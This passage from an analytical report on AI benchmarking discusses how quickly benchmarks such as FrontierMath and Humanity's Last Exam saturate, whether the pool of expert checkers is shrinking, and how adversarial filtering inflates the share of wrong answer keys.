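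Epoch made the declaration because each problem had been solved at least once by some model. This criterion differs from the one in the previous section, but Tier 4 probably meets both. Astra leads Fable 5 by four problems, which could be luck, and there is almost no room for a model to score higher than Astra.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. If this had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Instead, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that access inflated the score.

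FrontierMath also shows how hard it is to predict when a benchmark will saturate. When GPT-5 was current, a researcher at Epoch AI gave it another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the researcher estimated that the share of problems solved by any model in any run would level off below 70%. That estimate may have been right for the models of the time, but extra attempts by one generation of models are weak evidence of how the next will perform.

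### Is the cycle speeding up?

The best-documented cases from the two lines above fit less well than one might expect with the belief, held by many people who work with benchmarks, that benchmarks saturate faster than they used to. The host of Epoch's podcast, for example, opens by saying that most benchmarks now saturate within months and only really good ones last a year or two.

| Benchmark | Released | Early top score | Later result | Time between |
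|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | 55% | Easy for the best model in 2023 | About 2 years |
| GPQA | End of 2023 | – | Saturated in winter 2025, in Burnham's view | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 87% in mid-2026 | About 19 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% with tools in November 2026 | 22 months, and not yet saturated |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |

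Tier 4 lasted the shortest time, but GPQA lasted about as long as GSM8K, and Humanity's Last Exam has already outlasted Tier 4. On ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the original grid puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, up from its predecessor's 7.8%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that benchmark as saturated too. But a handful of famous benchmarks can't establish whether benchmarks are lasting for less time or more, and the end points in the table mark different kinds of events.

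Ulurmak and Kurban make this objection in general terms. They accept that benchmarks replace one another, but consider it an open question whether benchmarks stay useful for less time than before, and they decline to estimate a typical lifetime. Before looking at the data, researchers trying to answer this question would have to define when a benchmark stops being useful. They would also need dated scores for each benchmark, with uncertainty estimates, to tell when the top models became indistinguishable.

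Such a study would also have to include benchmarks that haven't saturated yet. Suppose developers release four benchmarks at the end of every year, which saturate after one, two, three and four years. At the end of 2026, all four benchmarks from 2020 have saturated, after an average of 2.5 years. Only two of the four from 2024 have saturated, after an average of 1.5 years, and only one of the four from 2025 has, after one year. A list of only the saturated benchmarks would make it look as if lifetimes had fallen from 2.5 years to one, even though they hadn't changed.

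Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they have standard methods to handle it. Those methods would work here too, but they need complete score histories, which the two surveys described earlier don't provide. The time from first score to saturation also depends on how hard a benchmark is at the start. If builders now filter more aggressively, benchmarks begin with lower scores, and that time could change even if models improved at the same rate as before.

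The acceleration is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The more pressing worry for someone building a benchmark today is that it will saturate before it is finished. This partly happened with MirrorCode, a benchmark that Tom Adamczewski developed at Epoch. In MirrorCode, an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Adamczewski meant the benchmark to be very hard, but by the time of the podcast, before MirrorCode was released, models could already do many of the early tasks.

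Burnham advises releasing a few of the hardest items early as a trial, and moving to another project if models solve them. Adamczewski says that AI also speeds up benchmark building, perhaps by a factor of two, though this is a guess. AI helps less with finding good problems. Neither Burnham nor Adamczewski has been impressed by the tasks models suggest, although Adamczewski finds that newer models suggest better ones.

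### What should come next?

Burnham is optimistic and says we are almost living through a golden age of benchmarking. Benchmarks can reveal far more now than when models could do very little. Even a benchmark that is saturated on release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. If better benchmarks cost millions of dollars, Burnham thinks that cost should be compared with the revenue of the companies whose models they test.

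Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks will survive, but is more struck by how little they have predicted. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect the economy much more than such models did. Burnham replies that people read too much into the scores. A high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can answer self-contained science questions, which are only a small part of a scientist's work. Both would rather build benchmarks from tasks that someone wants done.

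*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by a writer at Epoch AI, argues that benchmark builders now have to give up at least one property of the classic reasoning benchmark. A classic benchmark uses only text, takes an expert a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and contains tasks that experts do better than models.

The easiest way to build a harder benchmark is to stop restricting it to text. At a staff meeting, Epoch's team laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, then asked models to find the step in the instructions where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. People seemed to manage the task in well under half an hour, though the team tested this only informally. Another option is to use longer tasks, such as a series of card games in which a player has to learn from experience.

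Burnham would also accept answers that are hard to grade, and suggests having them judged where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI models' solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. Models could also submit papers to conferences, articles to law reviews or stories to writing contests. Burnham notes that some academic fields are already short of referees, and suggests that AI companies could pay for the extra reviewing.

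This would make benchmarks more realistic, but it would bring back the cost of expert grading for every model. Burnham accepts that scores would arrive more slowly and that evaluators could no longer test each interesting new model on its release day.

Human grading doesn't prevent saturation either. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs, and graders judge whether the customer would have accepted the model's work. When Burnham discussed it on the podcast, the models' failures were obvious. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, produced an unrecognisable blob. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, while the other models in its comparison scored about 18% to 21%. As the obvious failures disappear, graders will have to examine the work more closely to find what is wrong.

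Another approach is to keep the same kind of test but replace the questions. The second batch of First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in June 2026. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right. Fresh questions protect against contamination, but they make it hard to compare scores from year to year, because the new batch may be easier or harder. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest keeping some stable questions in every edition alongside the new ones. But these have to stay secret to remain useful, so outsiders can't check them.

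The last option is to set problems that no person has solved. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős that Bloom considered important and difficult. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so grading is easy even though the problems are extremely hard. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

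GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. The benchmark therefore has plenty of room to measure progress, but it can't yet rank the other four models. Solving even one such problem is impressive, which partly makes up for this. *About FrontierMath* describes a similar idea behind Epoch AI's other set of open problems. Epoch sorts those problems by mathematical significance, with help from an editorial board, so that a single solution is meaningful beyond the percentage solved.

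The budget also has a large effect on the score. In extra attempts with more money and different agent setups, Astra solved three more problems, and each solution cost more than $300. Across all its attempts, Epoch spent over $220,000 on computing, about eleven times the cost of the official run, to reach five solutions.

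## Is the pool of people who can check the answers shrinking?

Benchmark builders who worry about running out of qualified checkers usually mean that as items get harder, a smaller share of people can tell whether an answer is right. They don't usually mean that the number of experts is falling. If they are right, each new benchmark would have fewer possible checkers per item than the last.

Suppose a country has 100,000 trained biologists. Nearly all of them can check the answer to a question from a first-year course, perhaps 2,000 can check one about RNA splicing, and 40 can check one about how a particular enzyme behaves in a particular kind of cell. If the country doubles its number of biologists, 80 people can check the enzyme answer, which is still far fewer than could check the first-year answer before the increase.

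A benchmark builder who needs two reviewers for an item can manage with only 40 candidates, as long as a few of them have the time, accept the pay and have no stake in the result. So even good evidence that fewer people can check each item wouldn't show that items are going unchecked.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who could check the items in an older benchmark and a newer one, using the same test of competence for both. The evidence is indirect, and comes from an experiment with scientists, a proof readable by few people, the cost of human baselines and experts' pay on one recruitment platform.

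### Scientists outside their own field

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, in 2023. While building it, they had experts review the questions and also had people try to answer them without seeing the answer key.

Each question's author had a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry, or was working towards one. A second expert in the field attempted the question and suggested changes. The author revised it, and another expert attempted the new version. Then three people with similar training in a different field tried it, so a physicist might get a chemistry question. They could search the web freely but couldn't use AI assistants, and they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

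The experts got 65% of the answers right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The outsiders got 34%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. These estimates are rough because people can also rule out an option or two, but the gap is large.

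Advanced training and a web browser were therefore not enough. A benchmark builder who wants an independent answer to a chemistry question of this kind has to find a chemist, and even the chemist will often get it wrong.

The gap between expert and outsider scores on GPQA is partly deliberate, since question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts answered correctly and outsiders didn't. The validators also had to find the answers themselves, which is usually harder than checking a worked solution. GPQA's figures are therefore better read as a minimum for the share of people who could check its answers.

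GPQA is also only one benchmark, so showing that the pool is shrinking would require repeating the experiment on an easier, older benchmark and a harder, newer one. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, Rein describes the trend from experience. In the 2010s, models were tested on common-sense questions that most people can answer. Later tests used questions at roughly doctoral level, such as GPQA's, and International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which very few people can solve. Rein says the standard way to show that one AI system is smarter than another is to find problems "that fewer and fewer people can do".

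That fairly describes the best-known benchmarks, but it concerns who can solve the problems rather than who can mark the solutions. Olympiad problems have an established group of experienced markers.

### Five people and a 1,147-page proof

New results in mathematics are harder to check than exam questions, because there is no answer key. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity, and "existence" means that its equations define a consistent mathematical object without any approximation. Proving existence is half of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. The other half, which the proof doesn't address, is to determine whether the theory rules out massless particles.

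OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form an independent group of experts. Gross recruited four others: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton, and Nikita Nekrasov of the Simons Center at Stony Brook, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Jaffe co-founded the Clay Institute.

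The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, fifteen days after the announcement. Its five members had about a million lines of Lean code and a written proof of 1,147 pages, too much to read closely in that time. A computer had already confirmed that every step of the Lean proof follows from the one before. In a progress report on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained that they were instead checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

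An expert has to check that the theorem in the code matches the announced claim. Suppose a company announces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the theorem in the code covers only even numbers below a trillion. The computer confirms the proof, even though it doesn't prove what the company announced. Anyone can spot that mismatch, but such errors are harder to spot in Yang–Mills theory, where the definitions are long and one missing condition can mean that the theorem isn't about Yang–Mills theory.

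OpenAI had supplied a formal theorem as the test of its claim. In a later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee says that this theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

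So the experts were left with only the part of the job that most needed them, which was still hard. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. A proof can be correct before anyone understands it, but other mathematicians can't build on its ideas until someone does.

The history of the problem is better evidence of how small the pool is than the number five, which Gross chose. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that with ten Balabans the job would have been done by the 1990s. If Witten is right, this area of mathematics was short of people decades before an AI model worked on it.

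Some of the best-qualified readers also have a stake in the result. The mathematicians Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge were working on the same problem and had posted unfinished work online. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. In a tiny field, people who know enough to judge a result are quite likely to be rivals or former collaborators of those who produced it.

For the first two weeks, however, access limited the number of checkers as much as skill did. The committee didn't release the Lean code until it had finished its check, and it held back the written proof until 25 November. A day after the code came out, the physicist and blogger Peter Woit pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official problem statement excludes "weak existence". A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but doesn't establish enough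 about the limit's properties. In Woit's view, OpenAI's model had proved only weak existence, which shouldn't count as half of the prize problem.

Woit's objection is about whether the theorem meets the terms of the prize, so it doesn't contradict the committee's finding that the Lean proof passed its tests. But it shows that someone outside a committee of five can raise a serious point about what a theorem means within a day of seeing it. Keeping a proof private while a few people assess it makes the pool of checkers smaller than it needs to be.

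The committee has since decided to release any further material without delay and plans to recruit more experts. Douglas and colleagues have offered to look at other people's work on the theory and have received several submissions, but they can't promise to review every one. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the committee's assessments of OpenAI's related results, on theories that include quarks and other matter, are highly incomplete.

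People put a similar amount of work into checking the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge took until 6 October, four weeks after the release, to publish its finding that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but comparing it with the paper was a research project in itself.

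In both cases, experts are struggling to keep up with what AI models produce. These cases are less informative about benchmarks, because a benchmark builder can choose problems with easily checked answers, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath.

### The price of a human baseline

A task can also be hard to check because it takes a long time, even if many people could do it. In the interview with Rein, Filan compares multiplying 67 by 34 on paper with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes if you know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation.

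Rein works at METR, a research organisation whose main measure of AI capabilities is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers try to keep this measure from depending on how rare a person's expertise is. They hire people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the relevant area, mostly software, and record how long they take.

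When several people complete the same task, METR combines their times using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. METR leaves out people who fail. Rein would like to use the failures too, since a task that competent people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest, but this would require more people to attempt each task.

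At the time of the interview, METR's hardest tasks took people between six and ten hours. Rein estimated that the baselines for its main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars in total. Some tasks had no baseline. For one, which involves breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, Rein thought the researchers had only estimated the time.

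Many of those tasks are now too easy for models, so evaluators need longer ones. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two human baselines for every task. The baselines would require 100 attempts and 3,200 hours of specialist work, or more than a year and a half for one person working full-time. They would cost $320,000 at $100 an hour and nearly $1 million at $300 an hour. If half the attempts failed after taking just as long, getting two successful attempts per task would take 6,400 hours.

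The baselines take longer when fewer people are qualified to do them. With 50 people, each has to work 64 hours, and the baselines could be finished within a few weeks. With five, each has to work 640 hours, or 16 full-time weeks, and a model released in the meantime might be able to do most of the tasks.

These costs could make human baselines rarer even if the number of qualified people doesn't fall. A software engineer who can do a 32-hour task may be no rarer than one who can do an eight-hour task, but the baseline costs four times as much. A benchmark's baselines also have to be paid for only once, whereas marking open-ended work is a repeated expense. Baselines currently cost less than the tasks themselves. In the interview, Rein says that creating tasks, or finding good ones in real work and adapting them, is the most expensive and difficult part.

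### What experts earn on one platform

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, 2026) makes the fullest economic argument that benchmark building will run short of experts. It uses pay as an indicator of scarcity, since employers should have to pay qualified people more if they are scarce.

A benchmark item is most useful for telling models apart when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. For example, two models might solve an easy item 99% and 98% of the time and a very hard one 2% and 1% of the time, but one of middling difficulty 60% and 40% of the time. As models improve, the useful items are the ones that used to be too hard, and people have to keep writing more of them.

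Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark's validity, meaning how much people can learn from its scores about a model's real quality, as a stock. Each year the stock loses a fraction δ, because models improve and developers train towards the test, and benchmark builders add an amount *A* of new validity. If *B* is this year's stock, next year's is (1 − δ)*B* + *A*. With a stock of 50 and a δ of 30%, builders have to add 15 a year to keep it at 50. If models improve faster and δ rises to 50%, they have to add 25. In Esposito and Zhang's model, *A* depends partly on the supply of elite experts.

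Esposito and Zhang next assume that the cost of a new item is a convex function of its difficulty, which means that each step up in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. For example, items at four levels of difficulty might cost $100, $200, $400 and $800, rather than rising by $100 each time. They reason that harder items need rarer people. To write items that can stump a leading model, someone must know the field deeply, have judgement that no rulebook can replace, understand how AI models fail and be good at designing tests.

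Finally, Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will spend too little on this work. An item might be worth $1,000 in total to everyone who relies on the benchmark, while its builder can earn only $300 from it. If the item costs $500 to make, the builder loses $200, even though the item is worth more than it costs. They therefore want governments to fund benchmarks as public infrastructure.

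Their evidence for scarcity is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to do training and evaluation work for AI developers. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was close to zero for routine tasks and 35 to 50% for the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials.

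Esposito and Zhang also sorted the tasks into four equal groups by difficulty, based on difficulty ratings, completion times and how much the quality of the work varied, combined into one measure. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest group than in the easiest, after adjusting for the worker's field, credentials and experience.

This is decent evidence that harder evaluation work pays more, but much weaker evidence for the model's central assumption that costs are convex. Premiums of 5%, 14%, 24% and 33% across the four groups would rise in nearly a straight line, while premiums of 5%, 6%, 10% and 33% would be convex. The difference between the hardest and easiest groups is 28 points in both cases, so we'd need the two middle figures to know whether costs are convex.

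Even those figures wouldn't settle it, because difficulty has no natural unit. Stretching the top of the difficulty scale can turn a convex curve into a straight line. Esposito and Zhang would need to measure difficulty independently of cost or effort, then compare it with the full cost of an item.

Higher hourly pay may be only a small part of that cost. Someone who normally earns $100 an hour might get $105 for easy tasks and $133 for hard ones. An easy item that takes two hours to write would then cost $210, and a hard one that takes 40 hours would cost $5,320, about 25 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the extra hours, since the higher rate accounts for a factor of less than 1.3. In a case like this, a harder benchmark costs far more to build even if there is no shortage of people.

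The premiums could have other causes. Freelancers often get no paid leave, pension or guaranteed work, and may need a higher hourly rate to make up for it. Someone with a demanding job may want extra money to work in the evenings. But the premiums could understate scarcity, because they are measured against what people already earn, and a specialist surgeon's ordinary pay reflects how few specialist surgeons there are.

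The more basic problem is that the figures give levels, which can't show whether the pool is shrinking. If it were shrinking relative to demand, the premium for similar work should rise from year to year, but Esposito and Zhang don't report whether it did. Even a rising premium wouldn't prove that the pool was shrinking, because demand for experts might have grown faster than a growing supply, as often happens in a boom.

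The figures also don't support the paper's claim that only about 1% of professionals can write the items that matter. Esposito and Zhang say that a few people are far more able than the rest, but they don't count how many professionals have all four of the required skills. They list the relationship between an expert's credentials and an item's difficulty as an open research question. We would need to know that relationship to say how fast the pool shrinks as items get harder.

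Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and Zhang is at Harvard. Micro1's founder and chief executive, Ali Ansari, wrote a companion paper with both of them, *No Last Mile* (2026), which argues that AI developers will always need human data work and estimates that it will make up 5 to 7% of labour in the long run. Micro1 makes money by supplying workers for this, so it benefits if customers believe that they are scarce and permanently needed. The company also controls the data, though they may be accurate, and the detailed pay study was still an unpublished manuscript when *The Benchmark Ceiling* appeared.

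The companion paper's conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. Ansari and colleagues assume that AI systems become less reliable as tasks and standards change, and that human work restores their reliability. As long as both assumptions hold, there will be work for people. The result would be different if AI models learned to restore reliability themselves.

Nobody outside the companies that sell expert labour seems to have published data on what AI evaluators earned for comparable work in 2025 and 2026. Independent figures would help a great deal here.

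### Why builders still find experts

Benchmark builders have recruited many experts, which at first looks like strong evidence against a shrinking pool. Humanity's Last Exam attracted nearly 1,000 contributors, even though its prize money came to only $200 per question. Micro1's data alone cover about as many professionals.

The total number of people who can check a benchmark's answers can grow while the number who can check each answer shrinks. For example, an older benchmark might have drawn all its items from one subject in which 2,000 people could check everything. A newer one might have 100 items from 100 different specialities, each with 40 people who could check it. The newer benchmark has 4,000 potential checkers in total, twice as many as the older one, but only 40 per item, one-fiftieth as many. A benchmark can therefore have a long list of contributors even if the author of a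 given question is the only one of them who really understands it.

A stronger reason to doubt the shortage is that one person doesn't need all four of Esposito and Zhang's skills. If each skill were found in one professional in ten, and the skills were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would have all four. But a team can divide them up, as OpenAI's did for the olympiad questions in FrontierScience. The question writers supplied the science and learned where models failed from trial runs on OpenAI's models, so they didn't need to have studied AI beforehand.

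Items can also be hard for models without being hard for people. Rein says in the interview that AI systems are much better than one would expect at things that take people years of study, and worse at some everyday tasks. Epoch AI's furniture-kit test is an extreme case, since anyone who has put a bookcase together could check the answers. A benchmark like this can challenge the best models without relying on a few specialists, as long as models remain bad at the task.

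Borrowing graders from existing institutions also helps with occasional tests. The olympiad judges who marked AI solutions in 2025 followed practices that, as Epoch AI notes, had been refined over decades. But borrowing judges doesn't create new ones, and it takes time they could spend on other work.

Experts can also use AI to help them check answers. Woit reports in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups had set AI agents to work on it and were publishing explanations of the proof. If a good explanation lets a mathematician from a neighbouring field check a definition that only a few specialists could check before, the pool grows. But the explanation may contain errors the reader can't detect, so how much this helps depends on how reliably the AI explains the proof. More checkers are also of limited use when experts disagree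 about the work.

Some fields may still be short of qualified checkers, as Yang–Mills theory seems to be. Very long tasks may also become too expensive to test on people, even when plenty of people could do them. Across benchmarking as a whole, the evidence shows at most that a smaller share of people can check an item when builders make it harder by making it more specialised. It doesn't show how quickly that share falls, or how often builders have been unable to find a competent checker.

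Benchmark builders already have many of the records needed to tell whether the pool is shrinking. For each item, they could publish how many people they asked to review it, how many felt able to, how many declined because of the pay or a conflict of interest, and how long the check took. If builders had to approach three people to find a competent reviewer for one benchmark and thirty for its successor, that would be direct evidence of a shrinking pool. If refusals rose while the number of competent people stayed the same, higher pay might be enough to fix the problem.

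## Do harder benchmarks contain more wrong answer keys?

Benchmark builders need expert checkers mainly to catch wrong answer keys, and adversarial filtering makes wrong keys more common. Builders who use it keep a question when a model's answer differs from the key. Usually the model is wrong, but sometimes the key is. If a chemistry question has a wrong key and the model answers correctly, the model appears to have failed, so the builders keep the question.

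Suppose contributors submit 10,000 items, and 5% of them, or 500, have wrong keys. Models contradict 95% of those keys, so 475 of the faulty items get through the filter. On the other 25, the models make the same mistake as the author. The number of sound items that get through depends on how good the models are:

| Sound items the models miss | Sound items kept | Items with wrong keys kept | Share of kept items with wrong keys |
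|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 10% | 950 | 475 | 33% |
| 2% | 190 | 475 | 71% |

The contributors are equally careful in all three rows, and only the models differ. If *e* is the proportion of submitted items with wrong keys, *c* is the proportion of those keys that models contradict, and *m* is the proportion of correctly keyed items that models miss, then the share of kept items with wrong keys is *ec*/(*ec* + (1 − *e*)*m*). As models improve, *m* falls towards zero and this share rises towards 100%. Contributors probably also make more mistakes on harder questions, which would raise *e*.

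Expert reviewers are supposed to remove the wrong keys after the filtering. If models miss 10% of the sound items, reviewers have to catch 425 of the 475 faulty ones to get the share of wrong keys down to 5%. If models miss only 2%, reviewers have to catch 465, and catching only half would leave more than half of the finished benchmark faulty. A shortage of qualified checkers would do the most damage at this stage, because reviewers who can't work out the answer themselves may have to trust the question's author.

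### How closely reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept about 13,000 of some 70,000 attempted questions after testing them on models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys, and models contradicted 95% of those, then about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers (26%) had wrong keys. Nobody knows the real rate of author error, and some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. But even fairly careful authors could have sent the reviewers many wrong keys.

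Phan and colleagues write that reviewers were not expected to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. That is a short time for questions meant to defeat the best models, so reviewers must have accepted many answers on the question writer's word.

A thorough check would have been expensive. Reviewing each of the 13,000 questions once for five minutes takes about 1,100 hours. If a full check takes two hours per question, checking them all would take 26,000 hours. Had the organisers waited until they had chosen the final 2,500 questions, full checks would have taken 5,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have cost $500,000, as much as the entire prize fund for question writers.

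After Humanity's Last Exam was released, the organisers paid members of the public to find mistakes in it. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports that they removed every error correctly flagged by the time the programme ended in March 2025. They also looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, and removed those that were easy to look up. They replaced some of the removed questions with others held in reserve, and models' scores stayed about the same.

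### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse ran one of its agents, Crow, on the 321 questions in these subjects that had no image, and also had independent experts assess answers. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on how one interpreted the question.

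FutureHouse's more exact figure for the contradicted answers was about 29%, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. That is about 93 questions. One example in FutureHouse's own post asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and doesn't appear in published figures for the Earth's noble gases.

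The question is poor, but it is easy to see why it was accepted. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong, and a reviewer with five minutes could confirm that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table.

A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Published papers contain mistakes, and a specialist may know of newer results. An agent can also misread a paper or find one about a slightly different experiment. FutureHouse also had some interest in the outcome, since the audit showed off its software. But the agent didn't have to be right every time to show that the error rate was high. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

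The organisers responded with their own estimates. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers across the whole exam. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

The gap between 18% and 25% comes entirely from the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose three experts review each question, and each wrongly rejects a correct answer 5% of the time. At least one expert will object to 14% of the correct answers, but two or more will object to fewer than 1%. A strict rule, which counts a single objection as an error, catches more real errors but also produces more false alarms. Under the strict rule, the organisers' figure of 25% is close to FutureHouse's 29%, although the methods and questions differed slightly.

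### Repairing the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged whether each question was well posed and its answer correct. Several leading models then made eight attempts at each question. The team's own experts weighed all the evidence and passed 668 questions without changes.

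They tried to repair the rest. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections to each question, without changing what it was meant to test, and the team's experts chose between the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

Many revisions fixed notation, or an error in the worked solution that didn't affect the final answer, so it doesn't follow that 73% of the exam was wrong. Evaluators mark responses using only the question and the answer, so a bad explanation doesn't change scores.

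The team's results suggest that roughly a quarter of the questions without images had revisions that could affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on those where the team had changed the question or the answer, and by 10 points on all questions without images. Nothing had changed in the other questions, so the edited ones must make up about 10/38 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. Some of these edits only corrected symbols in the question, so fewer than a quarter of the keys may have been wrong.

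The errors were clearest in subjects where experts can settle the answer. In biology and medicine, 38% of the questions that failed the first check had wrong answer keys. If questions in these subjects passed that check at the average rate, about 28% of them had wrong keys overall. That is close to FutureHouse's figure for a similar set.

One of the team's corrections shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft the next few words for the larger one to accept or reject. It asked how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the chip performs the calculation slightly differently in the two roles, which introduces rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%,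 as the algorithm implies.

An engineer might reasonably defend the original answer, since real chips have rounding errors. The question should have specified whether it was about theory or hardware. Filtering is more likely to keep questions like this, because a model that gives the textbook answer is marked wrong.

The uncertain questions are more relevant to the supply of checkers. For each one, the team recorded why it was in doubt and what kind of specialist could resolve it. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors marked as uncertain roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers they examined after the first check. But the team had decided to repair only questions in mathematics and a few sciences, and some of the other questions rest on disputed facts or unstated conventions that no specialist could settle. A team with different specialists might therefore resolve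 many of the 689 uncertain questions that this well-staffed team couldn't.

The repairs may also be partly circular. Models helped flag suspicious questions and suggest corrections, though experts made the final decisions. If the experts deferred to the models too readily, some of the new answers would repeat the models' mistakes, and part of the 30-to-40-point improvement would be spurious. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its competitors, so the revision doesn't seem to have favoured it.

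The exam's organisers have now also released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 updated questions, 272 of them with images, according to *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of the benchmarks that the independent tester Artificial Analysis runs. Artificial Analysis divides the questions equally between reasoning and knowledge, and uses a model to mark the responses. It lists the original exam as a legacy benchmark.

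A smaller exam is easier to check thoroughly, but its scores are less precise. For a model scoring 70%, the standard error rises from about 0.9 points with 2,500 questions to 1.4 points with 1,000. It is worth losing some precision if most of the discarded questions were faulty, since they mainly added noise. Someone would have to audit a random sample of the new set by the same standard as the old one to estimate how many wrong keys remain.

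### Corrections to FrontierMath

A computer can check a response to a FrontierMath problem against the answer key, but the key is only right if the mathematician who wrote it solved the problem correctly. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 Tier 4 problems, nearly two in five of the tier, even though experts had spent weeks on each one.

Some corrections may have clarified the question rather than changed the answer, so fewer than 19 keys may have been wrong. If all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only a little over 60% on the original version. Earlier models may therefore have been better at these problems than their scores suggested.

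Wrong answer keys also complicate forecasts based on unsolved problems, such as the ten that GPT-5 failed in every extra attempt. If some of those keys were wrong, correct answers would have been marked as failures. Anyone repeating this experiment should have the keys checked first.

### When the key is a set of tests

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with their tests. SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, takes its tests from the original bug fixes, so the programmers who wrote them had one particular fix in mind. For example, a test might call a new function by the name the original programmer gave it. A model that fixes the bug but picks another name will fail, even if the task description never mentioned a name.

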